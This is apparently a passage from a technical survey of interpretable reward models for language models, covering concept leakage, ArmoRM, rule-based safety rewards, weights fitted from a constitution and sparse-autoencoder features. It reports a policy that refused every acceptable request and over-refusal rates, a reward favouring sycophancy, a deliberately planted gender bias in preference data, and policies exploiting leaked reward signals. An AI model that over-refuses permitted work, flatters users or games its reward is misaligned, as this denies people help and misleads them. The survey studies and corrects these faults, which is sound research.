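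This works because a probability also reflects how much an image looks like a 4. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even very low scores help to tell the digits apart. Similarly, a safety head might give harmless answers scores between 0.93 and 0.99 that vary slightly with tone or length. A gating network could use those differences to predict preferences, and a policy could learn to exploit them.

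The first network had never seen an odd-or-even label, so the leak can occur without training the two networks together. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) distinguishes three ways to train such a model. The second stage can learn from true concept labels (independent training) or from the first stage's predictions (sequential training), or both stages can learn at once (joint training). Researchers first found leakage in joint training, and Mahinpei and colleagues then found it in sequential training. ArmoRM is trained sequentially, since its gate learns from the outputs of heads that are already fixed.

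Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent yes-or-no facts and labelled each case "yes" if at least two were true. They jointly trained a model with scores for only two of the facts, and it reached an AUC of 0.999 (the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where guessing gives 0.5). A network given the true values of those two facts reached only 0.875. The extra accuracy came from information about the third fact, which either score could predict with an AUC of about 0.75. Any list of attributes for language-model responses is presumably incomplete too. If people like jokes and no score measures humour, joint training will reward the network for encoding humour in the "helpfulness" score.

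The obvious fixes only partly work. Mahinpei and colleagues added an extra unnamed score to capture the missing fact, but it did so inconsistently. Forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated also failed, because two quantities can have zero correlation and still depend on each other. ArmoRM's verbosity correction has the same limit. Even yes-or-no scores can leak information when there are enough of them.

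Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ add about the label y when the true concepts c are already known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty. In the digit experiment, the true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the digit is odd or even, the same as a coin toss. A predictor that is right 69% of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits, so at least 0.11 bits leaked. To estimate leakage in general, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare the classifiers' errors. On synthetic data, the estimates mostly fell as the built-in leakage did, though a few were negative, which is impossible for real information. *Leakage and Interpretability in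 Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses separate measures for leaked information about the label and about other concepts. Applying Makonnen and colleagues' formula to a reward model would require true ratings of every attribute on the same responses, which ArmoRM's training data lack.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign, provided that the model still responds properly when someone corrects its concepts. Its reasoning is that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that leaks nothing must give up accuracy and can't fully explain the right answer. This is a good argument for classifying birds, which don't change in response to the classifier, but it seems weaker for rewards. Training pushes a policy toward anything that raises the score, and the policy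 may raise it through leaked information that someone reading the names won't think to check.

### A reward model with ten labelled concepts

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model whose concepts could be checked one by one. Like ArmoRM, it multiplies named scores by weights that depend on the prompt:

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · cₖ(x, y), with cₖ drawn from a normal distribution with mean μₖ and variance σₖ²

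Each concept score is therefore a range. Suppose response A's helpfulness score has mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.3, and response B's has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.4. The difference has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5 (the variances add), so the probability that A is more helpful is about 0.73.

GPT-4o compared the two responses in each pair on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. All the pairs came from UltraFeedback. Because labelling every concept for every pair is expensive, Laguna and colleagues let the model request labels in batches of 320. Their best rule for choosing them was expected information gain, which compares the predictions p of several plausible versions of the model:

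gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, which would make the gain negative.) If every version gives a probability of 0.5 that A is more honest, the gain is zero because the versions agree. If half give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the gain is 0.53 bits because a label would indicate which half is right.

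Choosing labels this way raised concept accuracy faster than choosing them at random. A rule that combined uncertainty with influence on the reward came second, and picking the concepts with the highest variance made little difference. Preference accuracy stayed about the same under every rule, so two reward models can predict preferences equally well even when one has noticeably worse named scores. This is surprising because Laguna and colleagues computed the preference labels as a linear combination of the concept labels, which should have tied the two accuracies closely together.

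That setup also limits the result. The preferences were constructed to depend only on the ten concepts, so there was no missing concept whose influence could leak into the model's scores, as might happen with real human preferences. Concept accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4o, and the experiment used no human ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, found correlations between language-model judges and experts ranging from 0.40 to 0.94. GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.48 on counselling responses rated for five subjective aspects of safety.

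Laguna and colleagues criticise ArmoRM for repeating concepts (it has two helpfulness heads), spreading its ratings unevenly across datasets, and using a backbone already trained on the same preference data. They also object that it assumes every concept label is available, which is a little unfair because ArmoRM's regression skips missing ratings. Their most serious complaint is that nobody evaluated the concepts separately.

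They were more careful with their own backbone, choosing Llama 2, which came out before UltraFeedback. When they switched to Llama 3, which came out after it, the model's internal states already correlated strongly with the concepts, and collecting more labels helped little or not at all. They suspect that Llama 3 had seen UltraFeedback in training, which is plausible but unproven. Llama 3 can't have memorised the concept labels, because GPT-4o produced them later for this study, but it may have seen GPT-4's original ratings of the same responses. It may also represent these qualities better simply because it is a stronger model. ArmoRM is also built on Llama 3, so testing its heads on UltraFeedback would raise the same doubt.

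### Looking inside ArmoRM

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software for tracing a reward to parts of the network that computes it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP component, which processes each token separately. Every component adds to the network's internal state, and the head computes the reward as a weighted sum of that state, so the reward splits into one contribution per component.

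Nadaf compared ArmoRM with a Skywork reward model that outputs a single score, using RewardBench pairs sorted into helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In the Skywork model, any two of these groups shared at least nine of the ten components that contributed most to the score. In ArmoRM, they shared six to eight. This shows that ArmoRM processes different kinds of prompts more differently than the Skywork model does. It doesn't show that the honesty and safety heads rely on different components, because the groups are sets of test pairs and Nadaf measured contributions to the average of ArmoRM's 19 heads.

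A large contribution also may not mean that a component matters. Nadaf replaced each component's output on the better response with its output on the worse one, reran the rest of the network and recorded how much the score changed. In ArmoRM, the rank correlation between a component's contribution and the change from replacing its output was −0.28 for helpfulness, 0.13 for correctness and 0.08 for safety, with a mean of −0.027. The Skywork model's mean was −0.256. On its helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed most, but replacing the first MLP's output changed the score most.

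Nadaf suggests that other components can compensate for a missing late one, but that later components cannot repair damage to an early one. The replacement method may also exaggerate the effect of the early layers, because it copies values position by position between two different responses, so replacing an early component can swap in information about unrelated words. Either way, a list of top contributors is poor evidence about what a score depends on. But the test used only one pair per attribute, so the individual correlations could easily change with another pair.

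Nadaf also found directions in the internal state that should correspond to named concepts, and pushed the state along each one. In ArmoRM, the helpfulness direction raised the score most and only the verbosity direction lowered it, as their names suggest. But the confidence and hedging directions, which should be opposites, raised the score by the same amount. At least one of them probably tracks something other than what it is named for, such as how polished the answer is overall.

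Nadaf probed for bias by comparing responses with similar content but different presentation. ArmoRM preferred a confident tone and heavy formatting, while the Skywork model penalised both. Nobody had deliberately introduced these preferences, and Nadaf neither corrected them nor trained a policy. The results are only preliminary because the probes used one to three pairs per bias, far fewer than the 30 Nadaf recommends.

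### Tests that a named score should pass

A named score should agree with fresh human ratings of the same attribute on texts not used in training. Raters have to judge the attribute itself, because people can agree about attributes and still disagree about which response is better. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human raters found one response more cautious and the other more direct, but they split two to five on which they preferred. Internal consistency cannot replace human ratings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about language-model judges and recommends that developers count false passes and false fails against reference labels for each checklist item.

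How closely a score should match human ratings depends on the attribute. HelpSteer2's annotators agreed with each other at 0.79 on correctness but only 0.43 on coherence, so a coherence score can't be expected to match human ratings as closely as a correctness score. A score should also match ratings of its own attribute better than ratings of other attributes. If an "honesty" score predicts helpfulness ratings just as well as honesty ratings, its name is too specific.

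A score can still agree with the labels by relying on a shortcut. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model that used only surface form and found that it could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. They propose that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality and change it when a small edit does. If the same rule is applied to heads, adding a paragraph of true but unnecessary detail should raise the verbosity score and leave the honesty score roughly the same, and changing one true date to a false one should lower the correctness score without affecting the verbosity score. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested seven language-model judges and found that all of them were more sensitive to one type of meaningful edit than to another.

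Such tests need clean edits, and language models can now produce them fairly well. *RewardExplainer* (2026) compares ways of rewriting a response to add or remove one attribute, with other language models grading the results out of 10. GPT-5-mini gave plain rewrite requests 9.4 for adding an attribute and 8.0 for removing one. It gave 9.6 and 9.3 to a method that first located evidence of the attribute in the text. If a reward model's score for an attribute barely falls after a plain request to remove it, the reason may be that the rewrite left traces of the attribute behind.

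Correcting a score by hand should also have a predictable effect. In a weighted sum, the effect on the reward is guaranteed. If honesty has a weight of 0.2, raising its score from 0.4 to 0.9 adds 0.1 to the reward, whatever the score measures. A more informative test is to replace all the predicted scores with human ratings and see whether the reward then predicts human preferences better. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this property intervenability. If accuracy falls instead, the predicted scores probably contained useful information that their names don't describe. In the digit experiment, using the true concepts would have cut accuracy from 69% to 50%.

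Most of the recent studies that apply such tests examine language-model judges, and none of those described here applies all of the tests to ArmoRM's heads. The reviewer-question heads of Sharma and colleagues were tested against expert labels, with the uncertain results described earlier. A score that passes a test on one dataset may also not pass it on another. *BiasReducer* (2026), which edits attributes to reduce bias in five reward models, finds that the most useful edits differ between datasets and between reward models.

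## Rewards computed from weighted lists of written criteria

A head learns what "honesty" means from ratings, so a reader can't look up the definition it uses. Developers can instead write each attribute down as a criterion, such as "the response contains a short apology", and ask a language model how well a response meets it. The reward is a weighted sum of the answers:

R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ · cᵢ(x, y)

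Here cᵢ(x, y) is the judge's score for response y to prompt x on criterion i, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. The judge's score can be as wrong as a head's, but a person who doubts the judge's score can check it by answering the same written question. The designs differ mainly in where the weights come from.

### Weights fitted to preferences

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) wrote 13 criteria, such as whether a response is factually correct and whether it gives enough detail. A language model scored each response from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and the response's length was a fourteenth feature. They rescaled every score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then used logistic regression to fit a Bradley-Terry model with only 14 weights to human preference pairs.

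In one example, a user asks what they can create with Java. One answer is a full sentence about applications that run on a computer, and the other is the single word "Robots". The table shows five of GPT-3.5's scores, with the fitted weights.

| Criterion | Weight | Full sentence | "Robots" | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.17 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.23 |
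| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | −0.569 | 0.42 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 2.117 | −0.239 | 0.10 |

The full sentence scores 0.93 higher on these five criteria, which corresponds to a 0.72 probability that a person prefers it. Nearly half of the gap comes from factuality, which is odd because people do program robots in Java. GPT-3.5 probably marked the lower-scoring answer down on every criterion because it was a poor answer overall, which would be another example of the halo effect.

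Go and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary reward model by using each to pick the best of 16 responses from the same small policy. Claude 2 then judged each pick against a random response from that policy. With the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model scoring the criteria, the picks won 74.2% of the time. Picks by an ordinary reward model built from the same Flan-T5 and trained on the same data won 58.8%. But asking Flan-T5 only the helpfulness question gave 70.7%, and the standard errors are about 3 points. Most of the gain came from asking a language model a direct question, and it is unclear whether splitting the question into 14 parts added anything. Go and colleagues suspect that their preference dataset was too small for the ordinary reward model.

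### Weights fitted to written rules

OpenAI's rule-based rewards take the weights from a safety specification instead of from people's preferences. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start with rules that say which requests a model should refuse and how. They break the rules into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains judgmental language", and a language model estimates the probability that each is true. There are about 20 such features for each type of request. Their weighted sum is added to the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

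R(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

The rules also rank responses. When a model should refuse, a brief apology with a clear refusal is best, a judgmental refusal is worse, and a response that contains the forbidden content is worst. Mu and colleagues had a language model write responses of each kind, then chose the weights that make the total reward follow the ranking. For each pair, the penalty is

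loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

If the polite refusal scores 2.0 and the judgmental one 1.4, the loss is 0.4. It falls to zero once the polite refusal scores at least one point higher. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the team used to improve the judge's instructions.

These weights are easy to misread because they compensate for the helpfulness reward model's scores. If that model scores a full answer to a dangerous request 3 points above a refusal, the rules must contribute at least 4 points in favor of the refusal. A large weight may therefore mean only that the helpfulness score needed a large correction.

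Team members evaluated the trained policies without knowing which was which. The policy trained on the helpfulness reward alone avoided forbidden content in 93.6% of responses and complied with 98.1% of acceptable requests. Adding the rules raised the first figure to 97.3% and lowered the second to 97.0%. A policy trained with human safety labels instead of the rules avoided forbidden content in every response but complied with only 84.7% of acceptable requests.

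An earlier version of that human-labelled reward model had a worse, unintended fault. The policy trained on it refused every acceptable request in the evaluation set. Mu and colleagues discovered this only by testing the policy, then traced it to the preference data, which had too few examples of annotators ranking needless refusals low. After they added such examples, the next policy no longer refused everything. They argue that written rules penalize needless refusals directly and let engineers check the rankings before training starts.

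### Weights set by hand

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a separate list of criteria for each prompt. For a question about chest pain, the list might give 3 points for advice to call an ambulance, 1 for asking about other symptoms and 1 for plain language. The paper presents this as a generalisation of training on problems with checkable answers. If the only criterion is whether the answer matches the known solution, and its weight is 1, the reward is the usual 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

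Written criteria can help even when a program can check the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes criteria that penalise spurious steps in a mathematical argument, which a check of the final answer would miss.

According to *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), *Rubrics as Rewards* uses hand-set weights, and so does QA-LIGN, a 2025 method that turns a constitution (a document describing how an AI system should behave) into questions about each response. A hand-set weight has a clear meaning because it reflects what someone intended, but the reward can still count the same quality twice. If "helpful" and "gives enough detail" each have a weight of 1, and extra detail raises both scores by a point, the reward rises by two points. Mu and colleagues also tried hand-set weights. The resulting policies generally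 refused more acceptable requests than policies trained with fitted weights, though some were safer.

### From a constitution to 89 weights

Gaebler and colleagues built the most comprehensive of these lists from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 divided the document into sections and wrote criteria for each. Every criterion has a definition, a scale, the passage it came from and notes for the judge. One criterion concerns clever arguments for crossing an absolute limit. A response gets 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it wavers and 2 if it crosses the limit or comes close.

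The team then revised the list in several rounds, partly by having a language model score the same responses repeatedly to find criteria that gave inconsistent results. They split any criterion that combined two behaviours. A single score for political balance could not distinguish a response that argues both sides from one that argues neither, so they replaced it with one score for liberal argument and one for conservative argument.

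The finished list has 329 criteria, about 60% of them on avoiding harm and being helpful. Many never apply to the prompts in the experiments, so Gaebler and colleagues kept only 89: those whose scores varied enough, plus any they planned to adjust. Scores varied enough if their entropy was at least 0.47 bits in one of the tasks, the same as a yes-or-no score that is "yes" 10% of the time.

They used three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each scored candidate responses on the 89 criteria. With the full constitution in its prompt, it also picked the best candidate, then the best of the rest, and so on. The weights came from a Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. At each step, it assumes

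P(y is picked next) = exp(R(y)) / (sum of exp(R) over the remaining candidates)

If three candidates have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the first has a 58% chance of being picked first. The fit uses no human preferences, so each reward describes how one model applied the constitution.

These 89 weights are the same for every prompt, unlike ArmoRM's, but there are too many of them for the reward to be simulatable in Lipton's sense.

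Gaebler and colleagues compared the rankings with those of five neural reward models, including three from Skywork and the 27-billion-parameter QRM. On requests where helpfulness and safety conflict, the rewards fitted with Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as well as those models agreed with each other. For GPT-OSS the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower on the other tasks. Agreement with the neural models makes the rewards for Gemma and Qwen look plausible, but it doesn't show that they are accurate, since the neural models may share biases that a better reward would avoid.

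### What changing the weights did

To change a behaviour, Gaebler and colleagues edit a few weights and leave the others alone. For political lean, the new reward is

R′ = R + (β/2) · σ · (conservative argument − liberal argument)

where σ is the standard deviation of the original reward over the candidates. With β = 1, a response that scores one point higher on conservative argument and one point lower on liberal argument gains one standard deviation of reward. The team then picks the highest-scoring candidate for each of 1,000 prompts and fine-tunes the model on those responses.

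Raising β moved all three models to the right and lowering it moved them to the left, including on seven topics that the training questions left out, such as abortion and guns. The range was about as wide as the spread among the existing commercial and open models the team tested, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that spread. This worked partly because the team had instructed the models to write candidate responses that argued each side at different strengths, so strongly partisan responses were available to choose.

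A second adjustment raised the weights of four helpfulness criteria, including "treating the user as an intelligent adult" and "engagement with the user's final goals". The models became more helpful but also more harmful, although none of the criteria's names refers to harm. The prompts came from a dataset of mostly dangerous requests, and the team had selected cases where the more helpful response was also the less safe one. A reader therefore needs to know the prompts as well as the criteria to predict a weight's effect.

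The two adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the helpfulness weights made some models more liberal, especially a Gemma model trained with a strong conservative weighting. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed roughly stable. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the politically adjusted Gemma models generally scored higher than the original Gemma model, while the adjusted Qwen and GPT-OSS models generally scored lower than their originals. Each test used only 200 items, so a change of 5 points could be due to chance.

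These policies learned from a fixed set of candidate responses. Reinforcement learning would let a policy search for responses that exploit the criteria, a possibility that Gaebler and colleagues leave open.

### A positive weight on sycophancy

The clearest fault found by reading these weights was in the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings, which had a positive weight on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Between two responses with equal scores on everything else, this reward favoured the more sycophantic one. Nobody had planted the fault. Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, and Gemma had the full constitution in its prompt when it made the rankings. The corresponding weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

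The finding depends on measuring sycophancy accurately, which is hard from one response. Praise for a poem may be flattery, or the poem may be good. An early version of the criterion looked for features such as praise, but Gaebler and colleagues replaced it with a counterfactual test. The judge removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response and compares it with the original. Suppose a user says they dislike a maths solution and the model rates it 3 out of 5, but rates it 5 without that remark. The remark moved the rating towards the user's opinion, so the original response counts as sycophantic.

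To correct the fault, the team subtracted a penalty for sycophancy. They also penalised "performative independence", which means shifting a judgement away from the user's opinion. Without this second penalty, the reward might have favoured models that contradict users for show.

Then they fine-tuned all three models with penalties of different sizes and asked each model to rate the same texts twice, once after the user claimed to like the text and once after the user claimed to dislike it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the average gap between the two ratings. Training used only poems and maths solutions, but the gap also shrank for arguments. At the stronger penalties it was smaller than in any existing model they tested. Some gap remained, partly because the judge sometimes gives the more sycophantic response a lower sycophancy score. Averaging several gradings would reduce that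 error.

This is a complete example of finding a fault by reading the reward model, correcting it and getting a better policy. However, the penalty also reduced the gap for GPT-OSS, whose weight was already negative. The experiment therefore shows that penalising sycophancy works, but not how much of Gemma's sycophancy the positive weight would have caused.

### A planted gender bias

A list of criteria can also block a bias that the criteria have no way to express. Gaebler and colleagues tested this by planting a gender bias in preference data. They asked models to recommend one of two jobs to a person, where women hold at least 90% of the positions in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The team then flipped each preference for the less stereotypical job with probability q. At q = 0, between 52% and 58% of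 the preferences matched the stereotype, depending on the model, and at q = 1 all of them did.

They trained five neural reward models on this data, refitted the criteria-based reward, and used each to select responses for fine-tuning. As q rose, policies trained with the neural reward models made stereotypical recommendations much more often. The bias also spread to recommending films to men and women, a task the training had not covered. Policies trained with the criteria-based reward changed little on either task.

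The discrimination criterion measures how much a response differs from the one the model gives when names and pronouns are removed, but ignores the direction of the difference. Suppose the model recommends nursing over plumbing when no name is given. The biased data favour nursing for Ashley, which matches that response, and plumbing for David, which differs from it. Ashley's pair therefore lowers the weight on differing from the nameless response while David's raises it, so the two effects largely cancel. A neural reward model receives the names as input and can learn both preferences.

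Isley, Gaebler and Goel had already applied this idea to human evaluations in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026). A rubric embedding is a list of scores on written criteria that replaces the original text. A model given only those scores has less opportunity to learn whatever else influenced the evaluators.

This protection depends on what the list leaves out. The same list has separate scores for liberal and conservative argument, so a reward fitted to politically biased preferences could presumably learn the bias, although a reader would see it in the two weights. Other criteria might also correlate with stereotypical recommendations, in which case the reward could still learn some of the gender bias. The reward also can't express legitimate preferences that the list omits.

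The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The criteria-based reward learned from 200 of the hiring pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other tasks, while the neural reward models were fine-tuned only on 400 hiring pairs. The unaltered rankings may have diluted the bias. Training the neural models on the same mixture would show how much of the difference comes from the criteria.

### What the sign of a weight means

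A fitted weight describes a criterion's effect when all the other scores stay the same, so its sign can mislead when criteria overlap. Lipton gives flu vaccination as an example. Go and colleagues fitted their weights twice on the same preferences, first with GPT-3.5 as the judge and then with Flan-T5.

| Criterion | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
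| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

The weights for "readability" and "easy to understand" have to be read together because the two are nearly the same question. If an edit raises both scores by one standard deviation, the Flan-T5 reward changes by only 0.124 − 0.120 = 0.004. The negative weight in the second column therefore doesn't show that people dislike readable answers.

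Labels can also mislead in a simpler way, when a high score means the opposite of the feature's name. Go and colleagues have a feature named "too long" on which a high score means that the response is not too long. Its positive weight could therefore be misread as a reward for padding.

Leaving a criterion off the list can also reverse the sign of another criterion's weight. Suppose a judge's preferences follow 2 × warmth − 1 × sycophancy, but the list has no score for warmth. If each extra point of sycophancy tends to come with 0.8 points of warmth, the fitted weight on sycophancy will be about 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which is positive even though the judge penalises sycophancy. A missing criterion could also explain Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy. That weight is a fault in the reward whatever its cause, since training would favour sycophantic responses, but it doesn't prove that Gemma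 prefers sycophancy for its own sake.

Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version with sign constraints, in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. They left the two political criteria unconstrained because neither direction is clearly right. With the constraints, the rankings agreed with the neural reward models nearly as well as before, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.91 for Gemma and Qwen on the helpfulness and safety task, and the fine-tuning results were similar.

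A constraint guarantees that raising the sycophancy score alone will never raise the reward, but a sycophantic response can still earn a higher reward than one that isn't sycophantic. If sycophancy has a weight of −0.2 and warmth a weight of 0.5, a response that gains a point on both gains 0.3 in reward. In the example with the missing warmth score, the constraint would set the sycophancy weight to zero, so the reward would ignore sycophancy instead of penalising it. Constraints also don't correct for a judge that scores a criterion badly.

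### Weights estimated from demonstrations

PARED, short for Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations, needs neither preferences nor rankings. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, start with examples of good responses and samples from the policy. They describe every response by eight features z and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart:

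D(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · P(z) + b)))

P(z) contains the features, their squares and all their pairwise products. The reward is log D(z), so a response scores highly if it resembles the demonstrations. In the main experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, with separate answers for adults and children.

The features vary in how readable they are. Length in tokens is completely clear. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from a language model, which raises the usual doubts about what they measure. The rest are topic proportions from LDA, an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together. LDA doesn't name the topics, so someone has to look at the words and decide what each topic is about.

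The feature list is short, but the combination is hard to read. Eight features, eight squares and 28 products make 44 terms, and length appears in nine of them. So whether a longer answer gets a higher reward depends on how long it already is and on all seven other features. A reader can work this out for one response, but not by looking at a single weight.

Unlike the weights in the other designs, these weights reflect how the demonstrations differ from the policy's current responses. If the policy is already as harmless as the demonstrations, harmlessness won't help the classifier tell them apart and may get a weight near zero, however much it matters. Wiliński and colleagues refit the classifier as the policy improves, so an interpretation of the weights can become outdated during training.

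They tested the reward on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare each trained policy with the original model. A policy fine-tuned to imitate 4,000 demonstrations won 79.0% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Further training with PARED raised this to 85.8%, while further training on a plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered it to 73.8%. PARED had an advantage over the plain average only when the policy had first been fine-tuned. Without that stage, PARED won 72.1% and the plain average won 72.4%.

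## Features found by training and named afterwards

A list of criteria can only contain qualities that someone thought of. Researchers can instead let training find the features and then work out what each one means. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal state with a few active features out of many. They hope that each feature responds to a single idea.

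*SAFER* (2025) applies this tool to ordinary reward models after training to find features related to safety, and *SteerRM* (2026) does so to reduce biases. SARM (Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model) instead computes its reward from the features, so it is readable by construction if the features have clear meanings.

### How SARM computes a reward

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built SARM in two stages. They first ran a Llama 3 model on about a billion tokens of web text and recorded its internal state h at the last token of each sentence, halfway up the network. They chose sentence ends because they wanted features that describe a whole passage, not single words. An encoder turns h into a list of activations z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

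z = TopK(W_enc · (h − b))

ĥ = W_dec · z + b

minimise ‖h − ĥ‖²

TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The number of features is 16 times the length of h, and k is 3/64 of that length. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, h has 4,096 numbers, so there are 65,536 features, with 192 active at a time.

In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues discarded the decoder and every layer above the middle, then gave each feature a weight:

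R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ · zᵢ(x, y)

This reward model was trained on 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. Training changed the feature weights and the layers below the encoder but kept the encoder frozen. Unlike ArmoRM, this method needs no attribute ratings. The reward is also exactly the weighted sum of the features. By contrast, a sparse autoencoder fitted to a finished reward model never quite reconstructs the model's internal state, so its features leave a little of the reward unexplained, as Nadaf notes.

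GPT-4o named the features by reading texts that activate them. These are some of the examples Zhang and colleagues give:

| Feature | Name | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | A text that activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 | The end of a maths solution, with the answer in a box |
| 5500 | General advice | +7.63 | The end of a book recommendation |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 | A warning against asking for sensitive information by email |
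| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | A joke set in a bar |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | Advice to delete evidence of hacking |

The signs of the weights look sensible. But the weights alone can't show which features matter most, because each weight is the reward per unit of activation and Zhang and colleagues do not give typical activations.

### Whether a person can follow the sum

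Comparing two responses can involve up to 384 active features, 192 for each. Reading all their names at five seconds each would take 32 minutes. In Lipton's terms, SARM is decomposable at best, and far too large for a person to simulate.

A shortlist of the largest contributions would help, but it can mislead. If the ten largest together add 0.5 to a response's reward and the other 182 subtract 0.003 each, the shortlist looks favourable even though the total is about −0.05.

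SARM may not need as many active features as it uses. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, cutting them from 144 to 48 lowered the RewardBench 2 score only from 62.5 to 62.0. Zhang and colleagues kept 144 as a compromise between readability and accurate reconstruction. Since the reward never uses the reconstruction, a smaller number looks better for someone trying to read the features.

### Whether the names fit

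Zhang and colleagues prompt GPT-4o to explain what the activating texts have in common and to rate their consistency from 1 to 5. They do not show it texts that leave the feature inactive, or check whether a name predicts activations on new text. A name can therefore fit all the examples and still be wrong. The "ethical considerations" feature, for instance, also responds to a routine closing line that invites further questions.

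Another feature, with a weight of +3.51 × 10⁻⁴, is named "numerical calculations and problem-solving". Two of its three example texts appear to answer the same question about heating water, one with 2,496 joules and the other with 2,508. They can't both be right, so the feature evidently doesn't depend on whether the calculation is correct. All three texts end by stating a final answer, so "finished solution" would fit them just as well.

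Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on a Llama model's internal states, and selected the features that best distinguished the two groups. These features separated the groups cleanly (silhouette score 0.79, where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters), which made them look like reasoning features.

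But 99% of the high-reward solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was closed reached an AUC of 0.70. Another that used only words and phrases reached 0.75 on fresh examples. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete. They recommend comparing features with simple cues like these before calling any of them reasoning features.

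Many of SARM's features have no name. Some are almost never active, and the texts used for naming came from one benchmark, RM-Bench, which is too small to activate every feature. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many features they named. They also concede that features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

The second stage of training can change what a feature means even though the encoder is frozen, because the layers that feed the encoder keep changing. The "general advice" feature could come to respond to something else that wins comparisons, the same kind of leakage as in jointly trained concept bottleneck models. GPT-4o's names at least describe the right model, because it read texts that activate the finished SARM. Comparing each feature's activating texts before and after preference training would show how much its meaning had changed, but Zhang and colleagues do not report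 this.

### Editing one weight

SARM's reward is a weighted sum of features, so an engineer can change what it rewards by editing a single weight. Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most strongly associated with the better responses to safety prompts, multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored RewardBench 2. Rewards rose clearly for good responses to safety prompts and barely changed for all other responses taken together.

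Part of this result is guaranteed because the weight of an inactive feature has no effect. The comparison also groups bad responses to safety prompts with all the maths and factual answers. If the edit also raised the rewards of those bad responses, the change would be hard to see in such a large group. Zhang and colleagues made the edit to demonstrate control rather than to correct a fault, and they don't report accuracy after the edit or train a policy.

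### SARM's accuracy

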